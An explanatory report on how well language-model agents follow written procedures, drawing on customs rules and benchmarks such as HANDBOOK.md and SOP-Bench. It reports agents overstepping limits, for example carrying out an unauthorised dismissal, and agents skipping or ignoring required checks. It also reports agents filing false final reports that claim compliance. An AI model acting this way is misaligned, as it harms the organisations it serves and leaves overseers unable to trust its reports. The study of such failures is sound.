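# Whether language model agents can follow human-written decision procedures, and why adding rules can lower their performance

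## What is a procedural decision rule, and what counts as following one?

A decision rule is a written instruction that links facts to a conclusion or an action. For example, if an invoice exceeds a certain sum, a second manager signs it, and if a plastic sheet is self-adhesive, it goes under a particular customs heading. Experts combine such rules into procedures for recurring tasks, which organisations issue as written standard operating procedures (SOPs). Customs brokers, medical billing offices and insurers all work from them. Many organisations now give the same documents to language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and expect the models to follow them. Results vary a good deal, and in some experiments a model did worse with correct expert rules than without them.

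Research on language models has often defined rule application narrowly, as combining a logical rule with supporting facts to derive a conclusion. Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) use the term more broadly in *HSCODECOMP*, their test of customs classification, to include applying human-written rules that guide a whole process of reasoning and decisions. These rules are harder than textbook logic because their wording is often vague and they depend on one another through exceptions and cross-references.

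### Agents, scaffolds and how a procedure reaches the model

A language model on its own produces text in response to a prompt and then stops, and it has no memory from one call to the next. A language model agent is such a model running in a loop. The model outputs a request for a tool, such as a file search or an email program, and the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result. The model then selects the next step, and the loop repeats until the task is finished.

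The scaffold is everything that developers build around the model: prompts, tools, memory, fixed steps and checks. Usage of the term varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" only for the layer that shapes what the model sees and "harness" for the software that runs the loop, but notes that many people use "harness" for everything except the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. A test of an agent tests the model and the scaffold together, so a poor score alone does not show which of them is at fault.

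A procedure can reach the model in several ways. A developer can put it in the system prompt, the standing text that the scaffold places before the user's request, so the model has the rules in its context from the first step. The procedure can also be stored in a folder as a handbook. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to test office work at fictional companies. Its handbooks run from 20 to 124 pages and come as PDF, Word or HTML files, so the agent has to find the right document and extract its text before it can apply any rules.

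Programmers tend to put standing instructions in a rule file, a text file with a name like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent reads at the start of its work. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent opens only when a task seems to need it. This saves space, but the rules have no effect if the agent misjudges the task and doesn't open the folder. According to *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), an article in a series by technologists at the consultancy Thoughtworks, the number of these options "exploded" within a few months.

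All of these methods give the model the rule as text, which takes effect only if the model reads it, retains it and acts on it. The alternative is to turn the rule into a rule executor, which is ordinary program code that the model calls with the facts of the case. The code always returns the same result for the same facts.

### Priority, descent and exceptions

Rules can be "hierarchical" in two ways, and many procedures contain both. In an order of priority, rule 1 is tried first, and rule 2 applies only if rule 1 does not settle the case. The typical mistake is to apply a later rule too early, perhaps because it fits the case so neatly. In a tree, each choice determines which rules apply next, so one wrong choice near the top makes the right answer unreachable, however careful the later choices are.

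Customs classification shows both arrangements unusually clearly. More than 200 customs administrations set duties using the Harmonized System, the international nomenclature for traded goods. Its codes form a tree in which the first two digits give the chapter, the first four the heading and the first six the subheading. Countries then add digits of their own. Six ordered rules, the General Rules of Interpretation, govern the choice at each level. The Swiss Federal Office for Customs and Border Security's *General Rules for the Interpretation of the Harmonized System* (2013) states them in about a page. Here is the substance of the rules.

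1. The wording of the headings, together with the legal notes to sections and chapters, decides. Titles of sections and chapters are for reference only. The rules below apply only so far as the headings and notes allow.
2. A heading for an article also covers that article unfinished or unassembled, provided an unfinished one already has the essential character of the finished thing. A heading for a material also covers mixtures containing it.
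3. If two or more headings fit, (a) take the most specific one. If that fails, (b) classify mixtures, composite goods and retail sets by the component that gives them their essential character. If that fails too, (c) take the heading that comes last in numerical order.
4. Goods that still fit nowhere go with the goods they most resemble.
5. Fitted cases and ordinary packing go with their contents, with exceptions for such things as a gold cigarette case or a refillable gas drum.
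6. Inside a heading, go through the same rules again to choose a subheading, comparing only subheadings at the same level.

Following a decision rule can involve both mechanical steps and judgment. The Canada Border Services Agency's *Guide to tariff classification for Canadian imports* gives the example of a plush pillow in the shape of a horse, which could be bedding (94.04) or a stuffed toy (95.03). Neither character dominates, so Rule 3(c) makes it a toy, because 95.03 is the higher number. A ten-line program could carry out that last step. Deciding that neither character dominates requires judgment, because the guide lists nature, weight, value, quantity, bulk and function as possible grounds for "essential character", and which of them counts varies from case to case.

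Exceptions add a further complication because they often appear far from the rule they modify. A revolver is an article of base metal, but it is classified under arms and ammunition, not in the section for base metals. In Chapter 71, the word "platinum" includes iridium and palladium, except in two subheadings. Office procedures are often scattered in the same way. In a typical personnel handbook from Panavas and colleagues, a procedure in section 12 may depend on an authority defined in section 4, a template in section 18 and a deadline in section 9. An agent that reads only section 12 can follow every sentence in it and still break the procedure.

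### A worked example: film for phone screens

Take a listing from an online marketplace: fifty pieces of "HD hydrogel film for all phones", made of thermoplastic polyurethane, a type of plastic. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, use it to show how their customs system works. Three headings are plausible:

- 39.19, self-adhesive plates, sheets, film and other flat shapes of plastics
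- 39.20, other plates, sheets and film of plastics
- 39.26, other articles of plastics

All three headings cover plastics, so the material cannot be used to choose between them. Rule 3(a) gives priority to the most specific heading. That is 39.19, which specifically describes self-adhesive film, whereas 39.26 is a residual heading for articles that no other heading covers. Rule 6 then requires a choice among the subheadings of 39.19. In the World Customs Organization's nomenclature, 3919.10 covers rolls up to 20 cm wide and 3919.90 covers the rest. The film does not come in such rolls, so the code is 3919.90. According to Zhang and colleagues, a model that answers in one go often chooses 3926.90 instead, identifying the material correctly but not giving priority to the specific heading.

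A stricter reader could object that Rule 3 should not apply. Headings 39.20 and 39.26 both begin with "other", so on a literal reading they exclude self-adhesive film under Rule 1, leaving no tie to break. U.S. Customs and Border Protection reasoned this way about an adhesive label material, placing it in 39.19 under Rule 1 because the heading clearly described the goods. HMRC, the British tax and customs authority, likewise cited only Rules 1 and 6 when it put a self-adhesive film in 3919.90. Both routes lead to the same code, but the deciding rule differs, which would matter to an examiner who checks the order of priority.

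The missing information about the adhesive is a bigger problem than the route. The Explanatory Notes, the official guidance on the nomenclature, restrict 39.19 to material that is "permanently tacky" and sticks firmly to many kinds of surface. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of plastic screen protectors from China* (2010) found that the light adhesive on some iPhone films did not meet this standard, and classified them under 3926.90. HMRC's *Information for ruling 600014679* (2026) also puts a plastic phone protector with an adhesive layer in 3926.90. The marketplace listing has no information about adhesive, and Zhang and colleagues' system inferred "self-adhesive" from the rest of the description. So 3919.90 is right if the film is permanently tacky, and 3926.90 looks like the better answer if it is not. The listing comes from HSCodeComp, whose answer key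 has 3926.90, but a customs-trained reviewer working with Zhang and colleagues thought the rules favoured 3919.90.

### Four measures of following a rule

Claims that an agent "follows" a procedure can refer to four different things, and agents can do well on one and badly on another.

An agent obeys a rule when its decision follows from the rule and the facts as the agent understood them. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, isolated this with poker. The models had to write down their estimated chance of winning, the chance they needed to break even, the betting rule and their decision. In one hand, a model put its chance at 42 per cent and the break-even point at 16.7 per cent. It correctly restated the rule, which was to raise whenever the gap exceeds five points. Then it called, saying the hand was of "marginal strength". A reader doesn't need to know anything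 about good poker to see that the model broke the rule it had just stated.

Whether an answer is right depends only on the result, so an agent can reach it by accident. For example, it can give the correct code but cite a rule that does not support it, and Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody will notice unless the system has to produce its citations. An agent can also get the wrong answer by applying a rule correctly to a wrong fact, such as a product sheet that misdescribes the glue. What counts as right also depends on the quality of the answer key. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution.

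Meeting every requirement is much harder than meeting most of them. The strict pass rate counts only attempts in which nothing went wrong. In one task from the handbook test, the agent must schedule exit interviews for departing staff. Three interviews must appear at the right times in a calendar that already holds 283 events, and the calendar must end with exactly 286, so one extra meeting fails the whole attempt. Tasks in that test have about 13 criteria on average. If an agent met each of 13 criteria 95 per cent of the time, independently, it would meet all of them in only about 51 per cent of attempts. Succeeding repeatedly is harder still. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75 per cent success rate per attempt succeeds three times in a row only about 42 per cent of the time.

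An agent reports truthfully if what it tells the user afterwards is accurate. A booking agent can fail to do this by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation. In failed attempts, Panavas and colleagues repeatedly found that the agent claimed in its final report to have complied, regardless of what had happened. This may be the most damaging failure for an organisation, since a supervisor often reads only the report.

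These measures need different evidence. The final files show whether the answer is right and whether every checkable requirement is met. Judging obedience requires some record of how the agent decided, and judging honesty requires comparing the agent's report with what it did.

The measures can give very different results, as an invented case shows. Three agents each have to use the General Rules to enter the code for a phone film in a spreadsheet, leaving all other rows alone. The glue is permanently tacky, so the right code is 3919.90. Agent A applies the rules properly and explains its reasoning, but enters 3926.90 because its product sheet wrongly describes the glue as weak. Agent B copies 3919.90 from an old entry for a similar film, but reports that it worked through the rules in order. Agent C works through the rules in order and enters 3919.90, but it also changes a neighbouring row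 to fix a supposed error, then reports that it changed nothing else.

| | Obeyed the General Rules | Right code | Every requirement met | Truthful report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | no | no | yes |
| Agent B | no | yes | yes | no |
| Agent C | yes | yes | no | no |

Only Agent B gets a strict pass, because the check covers only the spreadsheet and B's spreadsheet is correct. An experiment that scored only correct codes would rank B above A, although A applied the rules and B never opened them.

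## How well do current agents follow long written procedures?

Agents' results depend heavily on the test. In July 2026, the best agent working from handbooks of 20 to 124 pages met every requirement in 36.2 per cent of its attempts. With procedures of a few pages or less, some agents have scored above 90 per cent. Length is one of several reasons for the gap, and probably not the main one.

### The design of HANDBOOK.md

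Office requests rarely include the rules that govern them. For example, an email may ask for a dismissal, but the personnel handbook determines whether anyone may act on it. Panavas and colleagues built HANDBOOK.md to reproduce this situation. Its 65 tasks take place in ten fictional companies and cover finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. The requests have a median length of 53 words and often contain little more than an instruction to handle the day's unread emails according to the handbook. The agent has to use its 82 tools to find everything else in company files, an inbox, chat channels and a calendar. Some folders contain outdated documents, and two tasks include an old version of the handbook itself. The agent is not allowed to ask the user for help. A typical attempt takes about 17 steps and 30 tool calls.

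Experts from the five industries wrote ten base handbooks, and other experts altered one of them for each task. They changed the details that decide the outcome, such as who may authorise a dismissal, whether a laboratory result stays valid for six or twelve months, and how large an expense must be before a manager has to approve it. An agent that relies on what such handbooks usually contain will therefore go wrong wherever the altered version differs. The median handbook has 37 pages, and lengths range from roughly 8,000 to 79,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

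Programs do all the grading, with 824 checks across the 65 tasks. Of these, 592 confirm that the agent did something the handbook requires, and 232 confirm that it did nothing forbidden or unrequested. The second kind can be harsh. In the exit-interview task described earlier, the mailbox must still hold exactly its original seven messages, so an agent fails if it sends a departing employee a polite note about the appointment, though the request did ask only for calendar entries. The task builders also ran models on each task repeatedly and revised any check that a correct reading of the handbook could not satisfy. That should have removed many faulty checks, although the builders themselves judged which readings were correct.

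### Scores

Panavas and colleagues tested 30 configurations of 20 models in a single scaffold. Each configuration attempted every task four times, making 260 attempts per configuration. The best result for each of the eleven developers is below, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Attempts passed (of 260) | Strict pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94 | 36.2% |
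| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 23.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 41 | 15.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 35 | 13.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | 33 | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 31 | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29 | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 9.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 22 | 8.5% |
| Inkling | 5 | 1.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4 | 1.5% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The standard error on Claude Fable 5's score is about three points if all attempts are independent, and about six if the four attempts at a task always succeed or fail together. Its lead of 12.7 points is probably real. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 at 21.9 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 21.5, differ by one successful attempt. Changing a model's reasoning effort moved its score by at most three points.

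Many failed attempts missed only one requirement. Panavas and colleagues also calculated pass rates for the models available in June 2026 with one missed requirement allowed. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning effort rose from 21.9 to about 46 per cent, and GPT-5.5 rose from 21.5 to about 32. The two models scored almost the same under strict grading, but GPT-5.5's failures more often involved more than one missed requirement.

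The paper reports no score for human staff, so it's hard to judge how 36.2 per cent compares with what a careful employee would score under the same all-or-nothing marking. It also reports no run without the handbook, so the low scores show that agents often break long procedures, but not whether having the procedure improved or worsened their performance.

The evidence on newer models is indirect. In August 2026 Surge AI, where Panavas and colleagues work, still gave 36.2 per cent as the best score on HANDBOOK.md. It was then launching the Tuesday Work Index, which combines HANDBOOK.md with seven of its other tests. Claude Fable 5 scored 66.8 on the index. According to summaries on Surge AI's blog, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.7 in September and Gemini 4 Neon scored 71.6 in November. The summaries do not give separate scores for HANDBOOK.md. The index also seems to have changed, because the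 November summary mentions spreadsheet and finance tests that were not among the original eight, so the rise in index scores cannot be used to work out a HANDBOOK.md score.

Two other tests suggest that demanding office work remains difficult for agents. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave those two models and four others real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for employees. The leaderboard site for Panavas and colleagues' test also lists a tax test in which the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8 per cent of attempts at a threshold of 95 per cent. Neither test directly measures how well models follow a handbook, so it is uncertain how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 compare with the July models on that narrower skill.

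Surge AI has a commercial interest in the result. In a post of 31 July 2026, mirrored by Plushcap, it advertised the training data, tests and training environments it builds for leading AI developers. Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, a profile written for investors, reports that the company has contracts with a majority of the most valuable of these developers and has worked on both Gemini and Claude. A test on which every model does badly is good advertising for Surge AI's products, and Panavas and colleagues offer the tasks as training environments. But they have released the tasks, checks and software, so others can rerun the test. Developers could also train on the 65 published tasks, which could inflate later scores.

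### Four recurring failures

Panavas and colleagues read the records of failed attempts and found that most fell into four patterns, which recurred across industries and models. They give no counts, so it is unclear how common each pattern is.

In the first pattern, the agent follows an immediate request over a standing rule. An agent at the fictional Crestwood University had to handle the day's unread emails, including an order from the Vice President of Administration to dismiss an employee immediately. The handbook requires written authorisation from the HR Director or the Employee Relations Specialist before anyone begins an involuntary dismissal. The Vice President was neither, so the agent should have held the request and escalated it. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in all three attempts that Surge AI describes. It filed the ticket, had the employee's access revoked, requested final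 pay and announced the departure in the company chat. In one attempt, at a very high reasoning effort, it searched for the written authorisation, found none and went ahead.

The user's request may have contributed, because it told the agent to complete any action due "within X days" straight away rather than defer it. Still, the authorisation rule has no exception for urgency. The agent also can't just put the handbook above every email. In the exit-interview task, an email from the handbook's author legitimately changes the procedure, and the user says so. The agent has to work out who has authority over what.

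In the second pattern, the agent runs a check but ignores the result. Claude Opus 4.8, working as a finance agent, was clearing a suspense account, where a company holds entries it cannot yet assign. Any item over $5,000 needed a manager's approval in a particular chat channel. One $7,500 item had an approval message, but the junior analyst who had incurred the expense had posted it. The agent flagged the item, found the message and looked up five user profiles. It noted that the message might have come from the junior analyst, then wrongly decided that it came from the Finance Controller. It cleared the item and told the Controller that everything over $5,000 had documented approval.

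The agent applied the approval rule in this case, but it was wrong about who had posted the message. By the distinctions in the previous section, this was a factual error rather than disobedience. Panavas and colleagues instead present it as a check that the agent ran and then ignored. Surge AI's own account also uses the case as an example of details decaying over a long task. Repeating the approval rule more forcefully would not have corrected the name, but a program that compared two user IDs would have caught the mistake.

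In the third pattern, the agent skips the check. In one task, Gemini 3.5 Flash was preparing a prior authorisation, a request for an insurer's approval before treatment, at a fictional specialty pharmacy. The handbook required the agent to stop immediately if laboratory results were more than six months old. The result in the folder was from 29 September 2025 and the task took place on 30 March 2026, so the result was one day too old. Its date was in the file name, but the agent submitted the request to the insurer without opening the file.

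The fourth pattern is a false final report, which usually accompanies one of the others. Gemini 3.5 Flash reported that it had handled the pharmacy case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure." GPT-5.5 described the unauthorised dismissal as completing required actions. According to Panavas and colleagues, nearly every failed attempt ends with a false report, in which the agent often cites the sections it broke.

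Panavas and colleagues attribute all four patterns to one cause. In their view, a handbook works as one more retrieved document, whose influence fades as other material accumulates, rather than as a lasting authority against which the model checks each action. The failed attempts fit this account, since agents typically found the handbook and quoted it before breaking its rules. But the experiment did not vary the distance between reading a rule and acting on it, so the fading is an inference. The account also fits the pharmacy case less well, since the agent there missed a date because it never looked.

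### Tests with shorter rules

Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) at Amazon built *SOP-Bench*, one of two tests with almost the same name. Its 1,811 tasks are based on procedures in ten fields, including patient intake, dangerous goods and aircraft inspection. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote most of the material from short descriptions, and human experts checked it. The team then made some procedures harder by adding irrelevant background and unnecessary tools. The procedures are still short, at about 650 to 4,500 tokens.

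SOP-Bench tested agents with two scaffolds. Agents that only called tools completed 27 per cent of tasks on average, while ReAct agents, which alternate written reasoning with tool calls, completed 48 per cent. When far more tools were available than the task required, agents chose a wrong tool nearly every time. These scores are from June 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. A results page from April 2026, Wizwand's *Instruction-following and procedural reasoning on SOP-Bench*, lists 85 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on the scaffold, and 90 to 95 per cent for MiniMax M2.7. All five scores on the page are multiples of five, as they would be with a sample of 20 tasks, so they may not represent the full test. They still suggest that short procedures of this kind have become much easier for agents.

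The other test is SOPBench, spelled without a hyphen. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented its first version, with 663 tasks at a bank, a motor vehicle office, a library, a healthcare provider and an online market. Actions have between two and three preconditions on average. Before scheduling a driving test, for instance, the agent must verify that the user is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. Some actions require every condition to hold, some require only one of several, and some require the checks to be done in a fixed order.

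Li and colleagues wrote every rule both as text for the agent and as code for the grader. An attempt passes only if the agent breaks no precondition, leaves the database in the right state and carries out the required checks before acting. An agent that skips the checks therefore fails even if it guesses correctly, like Agent B in the customs example. GPT-4o passed 69 per cent of tasks, and the other models that ran on all five domains passed between 31 and 49 per cent. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, passed 92 per cent, but Li and colleagues ran it only on the healthcare tasks because of the cost. Scores were lower when preconditions were more complex and when users tried to persuade the agent to ignore a rule. These models are now several generations old.

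In τ-bench, another family of tests, agents serve simulated customers of shops and airlines under a company policy. The grader compares the final database with the expected one. According to Surge AI, each policy is three to five pages long and applies to every task in its field. A later version, τ²-bench, adds a telecoms company where the customer can also take actions, and τ³ has a banking test. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, now lists both the telecoms and banking tests among its "legacy" evaluations. That may mean the tests no longer separate the best models well, but the label doesn't show how well those models now score.

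### Trading under ranked rules

A trading experiment in *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested rules with an explicit order of priority, which were not the main focus of the earlier tests. Five models traded cryptocurrencies and American shares with simulated money for about 30 days in April and May 2026, making new decisions every four hours. Their policy had three levels. R0 and R1 were hard constraints, R2 contained preferences, and the lower-numbered level took priority in a conflict. One R0 rule capped the portfolio's leverage, so its market exposure could be at most five times its capital. An R1 rule limited how much an agent could hold in a single asset.

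A program checked the agents' decisions against the rules. A language model separately scored their auditability from 0 to 1, based on whether they had identified the right rules and resolved conflicts by rank.

| Model | Hard-rule pass rate | Auditability | Return over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8% | 0.88 | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.7% | 0.62 | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.4% | 0.78 | 3.1% |
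| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 0.68 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 61.3% | 0.51 | 4.4% |

The limit on a single asset caused repeated trouble, especially for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max. Often these models miscalculated what they would own after the trade, given existing holdings, the new order and price movements, rather than ignoring the rule. DeepSeek-V3.2 mostly stayed within the limits, but many of its compliant decisions contained little explicit checking, and some relied on a mistaken view of the portfolio. Such an agent may be complying partly by luck, or because its usual trades rarely come near a limit.

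Returns don't show how well a model follows the rules. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same, although their hard-rule pass rates were nearly 20 points apart. One month of trading is a small sample for ranking models, but the arithmetic mistakes are still informative, because the model had the right rule and failed at a calculation that ordinary code does reliably.

### Why the scores differ so much

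| Test | Rules | Role of the rules | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANDBOOK.md | 20–124 pages, altered for each task | Limits on a separate request | Attempts with every check passed | 36.2% (2026) |
| SOP-Bench | About 650–4,500 tokens | The task itself | Tasks completed correctly | 48% average (2025), 100% perhaps on a small sample (2026) |
| SOPBench, first version | Two or three preconditions per action | Limits on a customer's request | Correct action, database and order of checks | 92%, healthcare only (2025) |
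| LiveMACE | Three ranked levels | Limits on open-ended trading | Compliance with hard constraints | 88.8% (2026) |

It is unclear how much document length explains the difference in scores between HANDBOOK.md and SOP-Bench. Even the shortest handbook in HANDBOOK.md is nearly twice as long as the longest procedure in SOP-Bench, but the tests also differ in many other ways, and Panavas and colleagues do not break down their scores by handbook length. A longer document makes the right paragraph harder to find, but that does not explain two of the failures, in which GPT-5.5 found the authorisation rule and Claude Opus 4.8 found the approval rule.

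Familiarity probably helps agents on the shorter tests. τ-bench reuses the same few policies, so a model whose developer practises on it may learn them without reading them closely. Training on related material can also help. Surge AI reports that training a Qwen model on Surge's own office environments raised the model's τ²-bench score by 5.3 points, although the training did not include τ²-bench. The altered handbooks make such learning less useful and can make it harmful, because an agent used to the usual six-month limit can wrongly apply it when the altered limit is twelve months. CL-bench also uses rules that are new to the model and supplied in its context.

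Only the effect of strict grading has been measured cleanly, because the same attempts were scored with and without it. Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest reasoning effort, scored about 24 points higher when an attempt could miss one requirement and still pass. All five models in LiveMACE broke at least one hard constraint, so all of them would score zero if passing required completing the month without breaking any.

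How much those near misses matter is debatable. Panavas and colleagues argue that the missed requirement is often a control, such as an approval or a hold, and that an organisation that tolerates one violated control per task has given up on grading. That is reasonable for an approval, but serious breaches often fail several checks at once. The pharmacy agent failed every check for prohibited behaviour in its task, so it would still have failed if one were forgiven. The near misses may therefore include more minor slips than this argument suggests, and a breakdown by type of requirement would settle the question.

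Performance also depends on whether the procedure describes the task or limits it. In SOP-Bench, the agent completes the job by carrying out the steps, so following the rules fulfills the request. In HANDBOOK.md, the rules and the request can conflict, and in several tasks the right final action is to notify someone and leave the request undone. An agent inclined to do whatever the user asks will do well on the first kind of task and badly on the second. Yet o1 did well on SOPBench's healthcare tasks, where agents also have to refuse requests that fail a precondition. Those preconditions are few, and the text links each one to the action it governs. By contrast, the Crestwood agent had to connect an order in an email with a clause in a long handbook, notice that the sender was not one of two named people, and refrain from an action that the email presented as urgent.

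## At which step does applying a rule go wrong?

The final files don't show whether an agent failed because it misread a fact or because it ignored a rule, and the two errors need different remedies. Splitting rule application into five steps helps separate them. For example, a passenger might check a bag that measures 36 by 14 by 14 inches and weighs 98 pounds.

1. Read the facts. The dimensions add up to 64 inches, and the bag weighs 98 pounds.
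2. Find the rules that apply. A bag this heavy incurs a $200 fee, a bag this large incurs a $30 fee, and another rule covers bags that are both overweight and oversize.
3. Settle their priority. Only the higher of the two fees applies.
4. Draw the conclusion. The surcharge is $200.
5. Act on it. The agent charges $200.

The bag example comes from Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *RuleArena*, where a model added the two fees and got $230. They class this as a failure to recall a rule, because the model overlooked the instruction to take the higher fee. It could equally be a priority error, since that instruction ranks the two fees. Assigning an error to a step often takes this kind of judgment, and researchers classify errors differently. With that caveat, the weakest step seems to depend on both the task and the model.

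### Reading the facts

Wang's poker experiment separates errors of fact from errors of inference. Claude Haiku 4.5 played 150 hands, stating its inputs, the betting rule and its decision each time. A simulation independently estimated the chance of winning, and a fixed rule turned that estimate into a reference action. Haiku's decision matched the reference action in 62.1 per cent of 1,928 fully readable responses. Wang could interpret 653 of the 731 disagreements. Wang also repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

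| Source of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning off by more than 15 points | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision did not follow from the stated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Wrong inputs were the most common error for both models. Estimating a poker hand is hard, so an agent that reads an invoice total from a file should get its inputs right more often.

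Facts can also change while the agent works. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu et al., 2026) describes a game scenario with a single-use protective ward. Qwen3.8-Flash found the rule about the ward but kept treating the ward as active after an event had used it up, so its account of later events was also wrong. GPT-6.1-Sol kept track of the change and solved the task. The finance agent that misattributed an approval message in the handbook test also went wrong at this step.

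### Finding the rules that apply

RuleArena is an early attempt to measure this step. Its 816 problems cover airline baggage fees, American professional basketball contracts and income tax. Zhou and colleagues put all the rules for a field into the prompt, so the model only had to pick out the relevant ones. They measured recall (the share of necessary rules the model used) separately from how often it applied a rule correctly.

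On the easiest airline problems, without a worked example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 70 per cent of the necessary rules and applied 93 per cent of the rules it used correctly. Only 4 per cent of its final answers were right, because one missing fee makes the total wrong. OpenAI's o1-preview used 89 per cent of the necessary rules, applied 97 per cent of the rules it used correctly, and got 54 per cent of the answers right. Across the test, accuracy tracked recall (the share of necessary rules a model used) more closely than the other measures.

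Models mostly overlooked conditional rules, such as the oversize fee. In basketball, they also confused similar rules. In one case, a team below the league's salary cap could offer a player about $8.0 million under the exception for such teams, but the model used the exception for teams above the cap and allowed $12.8 million.

These models are several generations old. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) cites later airline results that range from zero for Kimi K2 to 40 per cent for GPT-5.1. On a 156-problem version of the basketball test, the best result in *Beyond Similarity* (2026) was 44.2 per cent, for DeepSeek-V4 working with a system that selected rules for it. The problems had clearly not become easy, but the set-ups differ too much to measure progress since 2024, and newer models may do better.

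RuleTrek has more recent evidence. Its 240 tasks spread both rules and facts across many files, in fields from tax to database administration. Yuan and colleagues tested eleven models, none of them from Anthropic, in two ways that bear directly on this step. In one, the agent had to find the rules in the original documents. In the other, it received exactly the rules it needed, with their dependencies marked. A wrong answer scores zero, and a right one scores up to 100 depending on the reasoning behind it. These are the results for GPT-6.1-Sol, the best model overall:

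| Field | Agent finds the rules | Rules supplied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 85.9 | 86.4 | +0.5 |
| Games | 72.0 | 69.2 | −2.8 |
| Software policy | 59.3 | 68.0 | +8.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 47.8 | 56.8 | +9.0 |
| Procurement | 26.9 | 43.1 | +16.2 |
| PostgreSQL databases | 25.5 | 25.2 | −0.3 |
| All tasks | 55.3 | 60.4 | +5.1 |

Supplying the rules helped a great deal in procurement but made no real difference in tax, where the agent did well either way, or in databases, where it did badly either way. Something other than finding the rules must have limited its performance in databases.

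Yuan and colleagues also traced each of GPT-6.1-Sol's failures to its earliest decisive error. In 54.9 per cent of them, the agent had the relevant evidence but chose the wrong set of rules. If that were the only problem in those attempts, supplying the right rules should have raised the score by far more than the five points shown in the table. Many of those attempts would probably have failed at a later step anyway. Agents may also have found the supplied list of rules harder to work with than the original documents, which would explain why the score for games fell slightly. In either case, counting first errors overstates how much an organisation would gain by fixing the step where they occur.

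### Settling priority

Suppose a shop refunds items within seven days, refuses refunds on opened items, and makes an exception for defective ones. An agent that finds all three rules still has to work out that the exception overrides the refusal when a customer returns an opened, defective item on day three.

*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this sort of interaction in 96 invented scenarios, each with five relevant rules hidden among 200. The eleven models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly with their reasoning modes switched off. Questions about which rule takes priority had the lowest average score of seven question types, at 28.4 out of 100, while the highest was 43.5. The models applied rules with exceptions correctly 34.6 per cent of the time, the lowest rate among six types of rule, though the highest was only 42.7 per cent.

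About 290 of the 1,056 answers cited all five relevant rules. Of these, 57 per cent mishandled an exception or a conflict, and 66 per cent misapplied at least one of the rules they cited. Finding the rules was therefore far from enough to ensure that models applied them correctly, at least when they answered without much reasoning.

The customs system of Zhang and colleagues gives a more detailed trace because it retrieves about forty candidate headings and narrows them in fixed stages. Its developers could therefore see at which stage each correct heading dropped out. The system's first choice of four-digit heading differed from the answer key for 158 of the 632 products in HSCodeComp.

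| What happened to the answer key's heading | Cases |
|---|---|
| The search never retrieved it | 35 |
| The first shortlisting removed it | 3 |
| The detailed comparison removed it | 16 |
| The detailed comparison kept it but ranked another heading first | 102 |
| The final scoring overruled it | 2 |

In 65 per cent of the misses, the system had the answer key's heading among its options but chose another. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to neglected priority rules. For example, the system classified a 1.75 mm 3D-printing filament made of the plastic PLA under 3907.70, which names PLA but covers it only in primary forms, such as granules. Plastic filaments thicker than 1 mm have their own heading, 39.16, whatever the polymer. The system matched the material but missed the rule that form takes priority.

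Most of the loss in customs seems to occur at priority, but this is uncertain for two reasons. First, ranking also depends on facts, and a system that misjudges what a product is will rank the wrong heading first without breaking any priority rule. Second, and more importantly, the answer key may be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues had a language model and then a customs-trained reviewer examine all 226 cases where the system's six-digit code differed from the answer key. These must include the 158 wrong headings, since a different heading makes the longer code different too. The reviewer sided with the answer key in only 34 cases and with the system in 96. In another 83, professionals could reasonably disagree, and 13 had faulty data.

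By that reviewer's judgment, at most 34 of the 158 misses were clear mistakes by the system. The reviewer saw the language model's verdict first and was checking the team's own system, so the audit may be too generous. Even so, the audit means that the trace is good evidence of where the system's answers differ from the answer key, but much weaker evidence of where the system goes wrong. Priority is still a problem among the 34 upheld errors, which include the PLA filament and cases where the system put a residual heading ahead of a specific one. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the 34 arose in ranking.

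### Drawing the conclusion

The most troubling errors in the poker study, though not the largest group, were the 218 decisions in which Haiku contradicted its own rule. In these cases, the model had a reasonable estimate of its chances and had just restated the rule correctly, so neither better data nor a better search for the rule would have helped. This finding holds whether or not the rule is good poker strategy.

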